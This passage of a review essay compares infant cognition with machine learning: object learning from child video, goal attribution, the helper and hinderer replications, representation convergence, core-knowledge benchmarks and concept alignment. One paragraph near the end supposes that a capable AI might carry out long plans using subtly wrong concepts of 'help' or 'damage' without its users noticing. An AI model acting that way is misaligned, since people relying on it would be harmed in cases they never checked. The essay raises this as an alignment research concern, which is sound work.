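The age of the children is another limitation, as it was with SAYCam. The recordings start at five months, and those from the single child at nine. Children who can pick things up and carry them record footage that shows much more about how objects behave than a younger baby sees from a cot. We also can't conclude much from the order in which the model's abilities appeared. It reached most of its final level in judging depth after 5 per cent of its training, but in outlining objects only after 70 per cent. The researchers warn that this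 partly reflects how hard each test is, and that nobody has yet given children and models the same tests.

### Is this architectural nativism?

Aw and colleagues place their model between Sutton and the nativists, and describe it as a form of architectural nativism. They count the network's architecture, its learning rule and the procedures for querying it as innate. Everything the network represents about cups and hands comes from the video. They think these results challenge strong nativist theories, in which much of the content is innate too.

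That description fits the network well. Like V-JEPA, it counts as an empiricist system by Long's definition. The procedures are harder to classify. The one for finding objects amounts to a short definition, "an object is whatever moves together when you move part of it". The researchers came up with this definition, not the network, and it is very close to the principle Spelke puts first in her account of the object system, that bodies hold together.

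They have two answers to this. First, every way of questioning a network contains some instructions. Even in feature matching, somebody has to decide which layer to use and how similar is similar enough. Second, the model is given instructions but no examples, so it never sees a correct outline. They suggest that evolution might have wired such procedures into the brain, and that these procedures are short enough to get through the genomic bottleneck.

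Both answers are fair, but the second gives nativists considerable support. An infant has no researcher to move a patch and measure the result, so if babies find objects this way, something in the baby has to choose the patch, imagine the movement and treat whatever moves as one thing. A brain that did this from birth would have an innate procedure for picking out objects, and most nativists would call that core knowledge. It would be a limited version, without permanence or solidity, but it would be specific to objects, whereas Elman and colleagues meant something more general by innate architecture.

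How much to concede depends on whether the procedures have to be innate. Aw and colleagues leave open the possibility that children learn them. DINOv3's score suggests that a learner can find many objects with a more general procedure, though that procedure also had help from the researchers, who tuned it on the test. A better experiment would let a machine discover its own ways of using the predictor. Running the full outer loop is impractical for most laboratories. Training the smaller model once took about 352 hours of processor time, so a million lifetimes would take 100,000 processors nearly five months. It would take far less computation to train the predictor once and then reward a second system for something an infant wants, such as picking up toys. If that system learned to move imaginary patches and group what moved, the designer would no longer have to supply the definition of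 an object.

### Other machines that learn from a child or a chick

Other researchers have obtained related results by training more ordinary networks on children's video. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported on networks with no built-in structure specific to objects, trained on about 200 hours of one child's recordings. Across a range of visual tasks, the best of them did on average about 70 per cent as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks learned broad categories and some ability to locate objects. But to get answers from such networks, researchers usually have to train a further layer on labelled examples, which no infant receives.

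Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues added words in the same year. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a child between 6 and 25 months old, and on transcripts of the speech in it. The network learned to represent a picture and an utterance similarly if they occurred together, and differently if they did not. It had no shape bias or other built-in rule about what words mean. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Those pictures came from the same child's recordings, though. With photographs of objects on a plain background, it was right only about 35 per cent of the time, so much of what it had learned was tied to one family's home. The transcripts were also already divided into words, whereas a baby has to divide speech into words for itself.

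Experimenters decide what a lab-raised chick sees, so they can know its visual experience more completely than they can know a child's from camera recordings. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood used a video-game engine to recreate the chambers in which chicks had grown up with a single object, and recorded what an animal moving around in them would see. They then trained vision transformers, a general type of network with little built-in knowledge of images, to produce similar features for views that occurred close together in time. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles.

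The comparison removes one argument for innate structure, that a newborn animal learns to recognise objects from less data than a general network would need. But recognising a visible object is a different skill from expecting a hidden one to persist. Pandey and colleagues' method would also suit this harder case. Researchers could train a network on the same views as the chicks that had never seen anything hidden, then give it the same test.

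## Infants' expectations about agents, helping and harming

Researchers have mostly tested these networks on objects, but much of what a baby watches is people, who move by themselves and usually want something. A baby might recognize that a person is reaching for a teddy bear, expect the hand to take a short route to it, and like people who help others get what they want. These are separate abilities, because a baby could follow a person's goal without caring whether anyone helps. There is good evidence that infants attribute goals and expect efficient action. The evidence that they prefer helpers looked nearly as good until 2025, when an experiment with hundreds of infants found no preference.

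### What a hand is reaching for

Amanda Woodward published the standard test of goal attribution in 1998. Nine-month-olds watched an arm reach for one of two toys, set side by side, until they habituated. Woodward then swapped the toys. Sometimes the hand went to the old place and grasped the other toy, and sometimes it took a new path to the same toy. The babies looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though that arm movement was familiar. They had apparently connected the reach with the toy rather than the place. Babies who saw an inanimate object about the size of the arm touch the toy showed no such pattern, so they didn't treat everything that moves towards a toy as wanting it.

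Many laboratories have since repeated the result, which makes it more secure than most findings about infants. The expectation seems to appear between three and five months. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, look equally long at both reaches. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave babies of that age mittens that stuck to toys, so they could pick the toys up by swiping at them. After a few minutes of play, the babies responded to the swapped toys much as older infants do. This fits Piaget's theory, since the babies seem to have learned about other people's reaching from their own.

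In a summary of her dissertation, Shari Liu (2021) offers a different explanation. She thinks three-month-olds already see people as making an effort to cause things, but aren't sure that reaching is a way of causing anything. The mittens would then show them that hands make things happen, which they could also learn by watching. In 2019 she and her colleagues reported experiments with 152 three-month-olds who had no mittens. When a person's touch changed an object, for example by lighting it up, the babies looked longer at a roundabout reach than at a direct one. They didn't when a short gap in space and time separated the touch from the change. Practice at reaching may help babies understand other people's reaches, but it evidently isn't necessary.

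### The shortest way round an obstacle

Expecting a reach to be efficient requires more than knowing its goal. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues tested for this expectation in 1995 with an animation of two circles. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched the small circle jump over a block to reach the large one. The researchers then removed the block. In one test the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar, apparently because it no longer served a purpose. Other infants had first seen the circle jump when the block wasn't in its way. They did not look longer at the jump in the test, so the shape of the path can't explain the result.

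A baby could pass this test with a crude rule, such as "things go straight unless something is in the way". In 2017, Liu and Spelke tested younger infants, aged six months, with curved paths. The infants responded to whether a new curved path was the most efficient one the scene allowed, which a rule about straight lines wouldn't predict. They expected efficiency even from characters that had been inefficient before. This looks like a prior about agents that a few odd examples don't overturn. Its origin is less clear, since six-month-olds have already spent months watching people cross rooms and reach for cups.

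### How effort reveals what a goal is worth

If agents avoid unnecessary effort, the effort they make to reach a goal indicates how much they value it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants a character that could jump over walls to reach either of two others. It jumped a low wall to reach one but turned back at a medium wall. It jumped a medium wall to reach the other and turned back only at a high wall. It reached both equally often, so infants could not have inferred a preference by counting visits. When the character could go to either one, the infants expected it to choose the one it had worked harder to reach.

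The result held in three experiments, which varied the height of a wall, the width of a gap and the steepness of a slope. An infant who only associated tall walls with liking would not have shown it in the gap and slope experiments.

Psychologists model such inferences as inverse planning. Someone who plans works out what to do from what they want, and an observer can use Bayes' rule to go the other way:

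P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | g, s) × P(g)

Here g is the agent's goal or how much the agent values it, a is the action, s is the situation and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(g) is the prior. The likelihood, P(a | g, s), comes from assuming that the agent weighs rewards against costs. For a character that can either jump a wall or stay put, a common choice is:

P(jump) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(R − C)))

R is the reward on the other side, C is the cost of the jump, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. The table uses β = 1 and invented costs. Each target is worth either 2 or 6, and the observer initially thinks the two values are equally likely.

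| Wall | Cost | Chance of jumping if the target is worth 2 (per cent) | Chance if it is worth 6 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 73 | 99 |
| Medium | 3 | 27 | 95 |
| High | 7 | 1 | 27 |

Suppose the character jumps the low wall for a blue target but refuses the medium one. If blue is worth 2, the probability of both choices is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. If blue is worth 6, it is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The observer should therefore be 92 per cent sure that blue is worth 2. For a yellow target, the character jumps the medium wall but refuses the high one. By the same calculation, yellow is 72 per cent likely to be worth 6. If both targets are equally easy to reach, the observer should expect the character to choose yellow about 81 per cent of the time.

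All of this depends on β. An agent with a β of zero jumps half the time whatever is on the other side, so an observer can't learn what it wants from its jumps. The observer has to assume some degree of efficiency before it can learn any preferences, which matters for machines that are supposed to infer people's values from their behaviour. The experiments don't show that infants calculate anything like this, because a simple rule that an agent likes what it works hardest for would give the same answer.

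### Infants and neural networks on the same test

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) turned experiments of this kind into a test for machines. In its videos, simple shapes move around a small world seen from above. A model first processes several clips of an agent's behaviour, then an expected and an unexpected ending. As in the tests of video models, it passes if its prediction error is larger for the unexpected ending. The tasks include Woodward's swapped toys and Gergely's missing obstacle. Another tests whether the model allows for different agents preferring different objects.

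In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues gave the test to 11-month-olds and several neural networks. The infants expected agents to move efficiently and to seek objects rather than places. The networks, which had been trained on the benchmark's animations, did not show the same pattern of expectations.

By then a different kind of model had done much better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) reports near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks. Its model combines inverse planning with overhypotheses about agents, so it can learn from a few clips how efficient a particular agent is and what it prefers. Its designers built in the assumption that agents plan, much as ADEPT's designers built in objects, so its success shows that this structure is enough for the test but not that it is necessary. In 2024 Matteo Bortoletto, Lei Shi and Andreas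 Bulling presented a neural network that improved on the best earlier results on three of the benchmark's five tasks. It was better at tracking which agent preferred what and at telling efficient agents from inefficient ones. The failures of 2023 were therefore failures of particular small networks, and they are very weak evidence about the far larger models of 2026.

### Helpers and hinderers on a hill

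None of these tasks tests whether babies care how an agent treats others. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the first evidence on that in 2007. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes, the Climber, try to get up a steep hill and fail. In some shows a Helper then pushed it up from below, and in others a Hinderer pushed it down from above. After the babies had habituated, an experimenter held out the Helper and the Hinderer to see which they would reach for. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the Helper. When the same characters pushed an inanimate object up or down, babies showed no preference between them.

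Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2012. The Climber bounced when it got to the top, and they reported that infants chose whichever character was paired with the bouncing. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) tested bouncing against a social cue, whether the Climber looked towards the top of the hill, and found that the Climber's gaze drove the preference for Helpers. This makes sense if babies need to see what the Climber wants before they can recognise help. The finding also means that a small detail of the puppet show can determine the result.

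Other laboratories had difficulty replicating the finding. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a related experiment in which a puppet struggles to open a box. Three-quarters of the nine-month-olds in the original had chosen the Helper, but neither attempt found a reliable preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the 32 infants chose the Helper.

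The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. They registered their plan in advance.

| Condition | Choice | Share of infants (per cent) |
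|---|---|---|
| Social: a Climber tries to get up the hill | Helper over Hinderer | 49.34 |
| Non-social: an inanimate object on the hill | Upward pusher over downward pusher | 55.85 |

Neither share differed reliably from 50 per cent or from the other. The percentages work out to 187 of 379 infants in the social condition and 105 of 188 in the other. A true preference of even 60 per cent would almost certainly have shown up in a group of 379, and the share in 2007 had been 93 per cent.

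### Does the null result mean infants don't care?

The simplest explanation is that infants of this age have no preference for helpers, and that the original result was a fluke or came from some unnoticed feature of the show. The failures before 2025 fit this well. But the hill is only one of many set-ups. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) lists experiments in which infants preferred characters who comforted others, protected them or shared things out fairly. It also cites meta-analyses that find an overall preference for prosocial characters despite the failed replications. However, one of the main meta-analyses dates from 2018, long before the ManyBabies result, and averaging published studies can't correct for the tendency to publish positive results.

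The preference may exist but be weaker, or appear later, than the early studies suggested. Woo and colleagues' first experiment gives this some support. At home, over a video call, twenty-four 11-month-olds watched a puppet show in which a bear lost its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back and the other always ran off with it. The two rabbits then appeared side by side while a voice asked "Who do you like?" The infants looked at the helpful rabbit for 10.1 seconds on average and at the other for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful one.

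Age can't fully explain the difference, though, because the infants in Schlingloff and colleagues' study were older still and showed no preference. The measure may matter more. Babies looked longer at impossible events months before they would search for a hidden toy, and they might likewise look longer at a helper before they would reach for one. But researchers interpret longer looking as surprise in studies of hidden objects and as liking in studies of helpers. Liking is a reasonable guess here, because both rabbits only moved their hands as if clapping, which is hardly surprising. A baby might also look longer at a rabbit because it remembers more of what that rabbit did.

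The preference is fragile even at 11 months. In a second experiment with 48 infants, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. In one planned analysis, the infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, but its share of their looking, 54 per cent, wasn't reliably above half. They showed no sign of noticing the change. When the opposite action came first, they showed no preference. Real people are far less consistent than these rabbits, so such a preference would be of limited use to a baby choosing whom to trust.

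A defender could also blame the test, since babies can't prefer a helper unless they have worked out what the other character wants. Woo (2023) found in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that infants and toddlers judged helpers in line with how well they understood actions as means to an end. If many of the ManyBabies infants never understood what the Climber was trying to do, their choices would not be evidence about morality. The ManyBabies researchers also excluded 44 per cent of the infants tested, which suggests that the procedure was difficult for babies.

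Lucca and colleagues had reported in the article that infants who habituated were more likely than those who did not to choose the Helper or the upward pusher (53.3 versus 49.2 per cent). This seemed to support the defence, as one might expect such a difference if the habituated infants had taken in more of the show. In *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025), they explain that the effect applied only to the non-social condition, where there was nobody to help. Across both conditions they found no reliable effect, although the data only slightly favoured there being none. The study's conclusions did not change.

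The hill experiment is now weak evidence of an early moral preference. Blaming the test is partly fair, but Hamlin and her colleagues originally found the preference in nearly every baby. Defenders who now think it depends on the right puppets, gaze and measure should say in advance which combination will work, then test it with several hundred infants. The broader claim that infants distinguish helping from hindering has better support. Infants' brain waves differ in response to helpers and hinderers in the box version of the show, though this doesn't show that babies feel drawn to one or repelled by the other.

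### Is there a moral core?

Even if infants reliably prefer helpers, that wouldn't show what they are responding to. Hamlin and others think the preference comes from an innate moral core, which evolved because people depend on cooperation. Spelke disagrees, even though she thinks infants have innate systems for representing agents and social beings. In her theory, the two systems don't exchange information until about ten months. A younger baby can therefore represent that the Climber wants to get up the hill, and can see two characters engaging with each other, but it can't represent helping, because helping means having a goal about someone else's goal.

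Hamlin (2023), in *Core morality?*, replies that young infants show a robust understanding of social goals and intentions. Her strongest evidence comes from experiments in which the outcome doesn't match the intention. In one she published in 2013, eight-month-olds, but not five-month-olds, preferred a puppet that had tried and failed to help over one that had tried and failed to hinder. If the result at eight months is right, Spelke's boundary is at least two months too late.

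People who share Spelke's view can explain many of the simpler findings without assuming that infants make moral judgements. From about four and a half months, infants prefer characters that imitate others. A helper usually moves the way the other character is trying to move, so a baby that likes imitators will often choose the helper. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need scenes in which one character imitates another and a third helps it. These scenes are complicated, so most experiments that try to separate moral from social responses have used infants near the end of their first year or older. By that age, Spelke also expects infants to understand helping.

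The ManyBabies result leaves the matter unsettled. It removes an apparent success at six months that Spelke would have had to explain. But if infants like characters that move in step, they should also have chosen the Helper on the hill, and they didn't.

### Five-day-olds

Newborns would provide the best evidence for an innate moral core, because they have had almost no chance to see anyone help. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin (2025), tested babies about five days old in a hospital in Catania. Each baby saw two looping animations of grey balls, shown side by side, in two trials of up to a minute each. In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one animation and avoided it in the other. In the second experiment, a ball tried to climb a simplified hill. The non-social versions kept the second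 ball's movements but made the first ball inert, so that nothing was trying to climb or to meet another ball.

| Experiment | Social version (seconds of looking) | Non-social version (seconds of looking) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 and 25.1 | 30.6 and 30.8 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 and 30.1 | 31.6 and 37.5 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 and 28.2 | Not tested |

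In each social group, 14 of the 18 newborns looked longer at the friendlier event. Geraci and colleagues preregistered the replication and meant to include the non-social version, but the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns before they could run it.

Learning is an unlikely explanation for these striking numbers. A five-day-old has had people approach and leave, but some of them brought milk and others pricked its heel. Work on chicks also suggests that such preferences are not learned. Female chicks that have seen nothing since hatching prefer two chickens facing each other to two back to back, and they may avoid an aggressor more than its victim.

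Geraci and colleagues use the word "moral" cautiously. They accept that the newborns may have responded to how well the balls' movements matched, and they suggest that the visual system itself may detect such patterns. Such a mechanism would still be innate structure specific to social scenes, but it could be quite simple and involve no idea of a goal.

Newborns may simply like to watch movement continue in the same direction, and the controls don't exclude this explanation. In the helping video, the first ball moves uphill twice and then the second ball pushes it further uphill. In the hindering video, the second ball pushes it the opposite way. The inert ball in the non-social videos never moves uphill by itself, so the push can't continue or oppose an earlier climb. In the first minute of the non-social hill videos, newborns looked at the downward push for 22.8 seconds and the upward push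 for 12.9, which suggests that they have some visual preferences with no social meaning. The preference for helping in that experiment also came entirely from the first minute, although in the repeat it lasted through both minutes.

The groups were about as small as those in the original hill experiment, which had an even more lopsided result. Testing larger groups at another hospital would help, as would a better control in which something visibly knocks an inert ball uphill twice before the final push. The ball would then change direction just as the climber does, but nothing in the scene would seem to be trying to get anywhere.

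## Whether machines need human priors to form human concepts

Adults who watch one ball push another up a hill can see that it is helping. They would also recognise help from a rabbit that returns a lost ball or a stranger who holds a door. A machine that had learned only that "helping" means pushing upwards could label every hill video correctly but would be wrong about the rabbit and the stranger. Whether a machine needs people's priors to avoid such mistakes depends on why people agree about what counts as helping.

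### What makes a concept human-compatible

A human-compatible concept is one that a machine extends to new cases roughly as people would. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) describes models that treat a concept as the set of all its instances. A person and a machine then share the concept of helping if they would put nearly the same events in the set, including events that neither has seen. A good test uses cases that rival concepts would classify differently, such as a character who wants to get down the hill and gets a push from above. People disagree too, so a machine passes if it agrees with the majority about as often as a typical person does.

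A machine can use a word correctly in every case it has seen and still lack the human concept, as the machine in the example did with "helping". It could also predict where each ball will roll without sorting the balls into helpers and hinderers. To share a concept with a person, a machine doesn't need the same internal representation. A short program and a child can identify the same numbers as even while storing the rule in quite different ways. Similar representations also don't guarantee a shared concept, since two networks with similar internal patterns can still classify different animals as dogs.

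### The argument from shared priors

The case that machines need human priors runs as follows:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many concepts.
2. People who have seen different examples still agree about most new cases, because they share priors.
3. A machine without those priors will often settle on some other concept that fits its examples.
4. It will then disagree with people about unfamiliar cases, even if it matched them perfectly in training.

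The bath toys and "grue" examples establish the first premise. The second is less certain, because people also live in the same world and correct one another's speech. The third assumes that only human priors lead to human concepts. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) points out that a machine's starting abilities can differ from humans', and a different prior will work if it favours the same answers.

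An example from grammar both supports and limits the third premise. To turn "the dog has barked" into a question, a learner could move the first auxiliary verb to the front or move the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "the dog that can swim has barked", where the first produces "can the dog that swim has barked?" *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) recounts that recurrent networks in a 2018 study learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 another team used the same training data with a different learning objective, and its models learned the rule based on sentence structure, as people do. The bias therefore mattered, but nobody had to build in any grammar.

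### Does the world lead every learner to the same concepts?

Machines and people may form similar concepts because some things in the world are more alike than others, as dogs are more like one another than like teapots. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Much of the evidence comes from listing the items that each of two models represents as most similar to a given picture or sentence, then counting how many appear on both lists. The overlap grows as models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

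Part of the similarity between models is an artefact. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that large models can look alike by chance, especially if researchers search many layers for the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity was left. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, larger models were still more alike in which items they place close together, but the trend largely disappeared for the whole pattern of distances between items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a global trend, so broader convergence remains an open question.

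Shared design can also make models alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random connections scored 0.864. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even real convergence wouldn't settle what a representation is about. Two networks might both respond to dogs because both respond to furry things on lawns.

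Models could converge with one another but not with people, which is the bigger problem for human-compatible concepts. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger image classifiers were more accurate but did not consistently match people's similarity judgements more closely. These models also learn from photographs that people chose to take, often with captions people wrote, so any agreement with people might come partly from this human input and not only from the world.

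### Training vision models on human judgements

If human concepts don't reliably come with accuracy, engineers can try to add them afterwards. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did so in four steps:

1. They started from an existing collection of human judgements covering 1,854 kinds of object. Each person had seen three pictures and picked the odd one out.
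2. They adjusted a vision model's features to match these choices, and how uncertain people were about them. The adjustment was x′ = Wx + b, where x is the list of features for a picture. It can reweight and mix features but can't add information.
3. This "teacher" then judged a much larger set of picture triplets.
4. Other models trained on the teacher's judgements.

The test used new judgements from 473 people. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model agreed with the majority, where guessing would give 33. ViT-B had learned to name photographs, and DINOv2 had learned from pictures without labels. As a control, some copies of the models learned from a teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgements.

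| | Three different categories | All one category | Two from one category, one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, compared with the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B, original | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-B, unadjusted teacher | 56.2 | 57.0 | 91.7 |
| ViT-B, human-adjusted teacher | 67.7 | 60.0 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2, original | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| DINOv2, unadjusted teacher | 49.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 |
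| DINOv2, human-adjusted teacher | 68.6 | 62.2 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |

The original ViT-B could tell two dogs from a teapot almost as people do, but its answers were close to chance when all three things were different. It placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after the training it placed them nearer to other animals. A model can score higher than a person on this test because the majority answer of five people is more consistent than any one person's answer.

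With the unadjusted teacher as a control, ViT-B still gained 20 of the 32 points in the first column, so that much of its improvement came from copying a good teacher. DINOv2 got worse with the unadjusted teacher, so its improvement depended on the human judgements.

The retrained models were also better at extending categories to new examples. In one set of tests, the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same category, such as different breeds of dog. Every type of model improved. With a single labelled example per category, scores rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy on pets rose 2.7-fold. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they don't separate the effect of the human judgements from that of the teacher.

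The second step is the most informative for the argument from shared priors. Adjusting the features directly, without retraining, raised DINOv2 from 57.4 to 66.1 per cent in the first column. Its features already contained the distinctions people make, but with the wrong weights, and a modest number of human choices corrected those weights. ViT-B reached only 41.0 per cent this way, so not every network has learned enough of these distinctions for reweighting to work. The first column also counts against the argument's second premise. People agree strongly about where a category ends, but much less about whether a lizard is more like a fern or a bicycle, so there is less human consensus to match than the argument assumes.

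### Inheriting human concepts from text

Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such training, yet in two of the three columns it agreed with the majority about as often as a person did. A typical person is a fairer standard than the retrained models, which Muttenthaler and colleagues stress did better than Gemini. Gemini likely did well partly because it had learned from language as well as pictures.

A model that learns to predict human writing can acquire the concepts that human priors produce without having those priors itself, because the writers already had the concepts. People who write about dogs, for example, have already decided what counts as a dog. The model also gets far more examples than a child who hears a word three times, so it can manage with a weaker prior. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which language models represent the nested structure of sentences in ways that carry over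 from one language to another. They add that these representations don't always generalise as people's do.

This is a good reply to the argument for cases the text covers, but a model can still go wrong on cases nobody has written about, including ones too obvious to mention. Hardly anyone writes that a ball under a cup is still there after the cup has moved. Models that rely on text should therefore be good at what adults discuss but do worse on things that babies seem to know.

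### Core knowledge in models that see and read

Li, Gao and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024, final version 2025). They wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities arranged by Piaget's stages, and tested 230 models on them. In one type of question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the abilities.

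| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Seeing from another viewpoint | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 83.3 |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 | 59.1 |
| Telling one object from the next | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Understanding intentions | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 30.7 |
| Using tools | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 94.8 |

Larger models were not much better than smaller ones at lower-level abilities. Li and colleagues class nine abilities as lower-level, and on seven of them, size helped less than it did on the advanced abilities. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at seeing from another viewpoint.

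The researchers also altered 45 questions so that the picture looked much the same but the right answer was reversed. For example, a photograph of a bridge that only seems to narrow with distance might be paired with one in which the bridge really does narrow. Most models beat chance on both versions, but almost none did equally well on both. GPT-4o did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered ones, which suggests it was relying on what such pictures usually show.

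These results are strong evidence that the models of early 2025 lacked some abilities that children have, but weaker evidence about core knowledge. Several of the "low-level" abilities aren't on Spelke's list, and children typically take years to grasp that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't make more of it. GPT-4o was as good as people at telling objects apart, which is on her list. QVQ-72B nearly reversed the expected order, with a high score for viewpoints and a very low one for intentions. Accuracy rose by over 6 per cent when the prompt explained the relevant concept, so the models had some of the knowledge but weren't using it.

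Newer models have closed part of the gap, at least in vision. *BabyVision* (2026) tests basic visual skills, such as following a line through a tangle, with 388 questions. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, below six-year-olds and far below adults, who scored 94.1. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports scores of 34.4 for GPT-5.2 and 14.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. By July, five leading models scored between 81.2 and 90.5, according to Moonshot's announcement of its Kimi K3 model (Kimi, 2026).

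The July models could run Python code, for instance to enlarge or measure part of a picture, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The same five models scored only 47 to 60 per cent on Moonshot's own test of simple perception, but no human score is given for comparison.

Tracing lines also differs from knowing where a hidden ball is. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) still report failures like those Li and colleagues found, and video models such as V-JEPA 2 lose track of hidden objects. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) should make it easier to compare models with children, because it covers several kinds of task and children of different ages.

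### Does missing core knowledge make models brittle?

Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* that these gaps explain why a language model can solve a hard problem and then fail when someone changes a small detail. They argue that people's complex abilities grow out of simpler ones in the same domain, while language models' complex abilities are fragile because the models acquire them without the simpler ones.

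They don't conclude that engineers must build in core knowledge. The knowledge may be present in a model but spread too thinly through the training data for the model to retrieve it, or models may fail to acquire it because they are trained on simple and abstract ideas all at once. They propose creating training data by using physics simulators to generate huge numbers of variations on classic experiments from developmental psychology, much as Zhang and colleagues later did with hidden objects.

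Li and colleagues' main evidence for their explanation is that models' scores for object permanence were only weakly correlated with their scores for most advanced abilities. They took this to mean that the advanced abilities lack foundations. But the result can equally support the opposite conclusion, because if models with poor object permanence do just as well on advanced tasks, those tasks may not need it.

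Luo and colleagues concede that their account may fail if there is more than one way to produce robust reasoning, and results from the strongest models suggest that there is. Kimi reports that K3 designed and tested a small computer chip in 48 hours without help. It also reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, which would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks. K3 scored 58.5 per cent on the test of simple perception, but it could not have kept a 48-hour engineering project on course if its skills failed at every small change.

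The claim that machines need human priors to form human concepts looks wrong for programming and mathematics. But it is still plausible that a model that loses track of hidden objects will be unreliable at tasks that involve them, such as clearing a table. Researchers could test this by training a model to track balls hidden under simulated cups, then checking whether it makes fewer mistakes in a real kitchen and whether its performance in algebra changes.

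If a machine can become highly capable without human priors, its ability doesn't guarantee that it has human concepts. Users soon notice odd concepts in a brittle machine. But a capable one could carry out a long plan very well with concepts of "help" or "damage" that differ slightly from theirs, and they might not find out until it encountered a case they had never checked.

### Concepts and the inference of values

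Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and machines have to align their concepts before they can align their values. In an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane and colleagues described one way a mismatch causes trouble. If someone stands in a bike lane without noticing it, an observer who assumes that everyone sees the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

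The standard method for inferring what people want from what they do is inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of the inverse planning described for infants. It looks for the rewards R that best explain a path ζ, and assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues infer the person's simplified picture of the world, T̃, at the same time:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

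They also give an upper limit on how much worse a machine can do if it ignores this picture:

gap ≤ γ × R_max ÷ (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

T is how the world really works, R_max is the largest reward, and γ is the weight on a reward one step later. The limit shows what increases the danger, but it can be too loose to be useful. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person wrongly thinks that one passage is blocked. The mismatch is then 2, its maximum, and the formula limits the gap to 180. But total reward stays between −10 and 10, so the gap can never exceed 20.

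Their simulation is more convincing. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but in two of three mazes she can reach the bakery only through buildings she doesn't realise are unlocked. She therefore goes to the restaurant twice and the bakery once. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred the restaurant. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred the bakery, as did 70 of 100 human participants. In the three easier scenarios, 98 or 99 per cent of participants were right.

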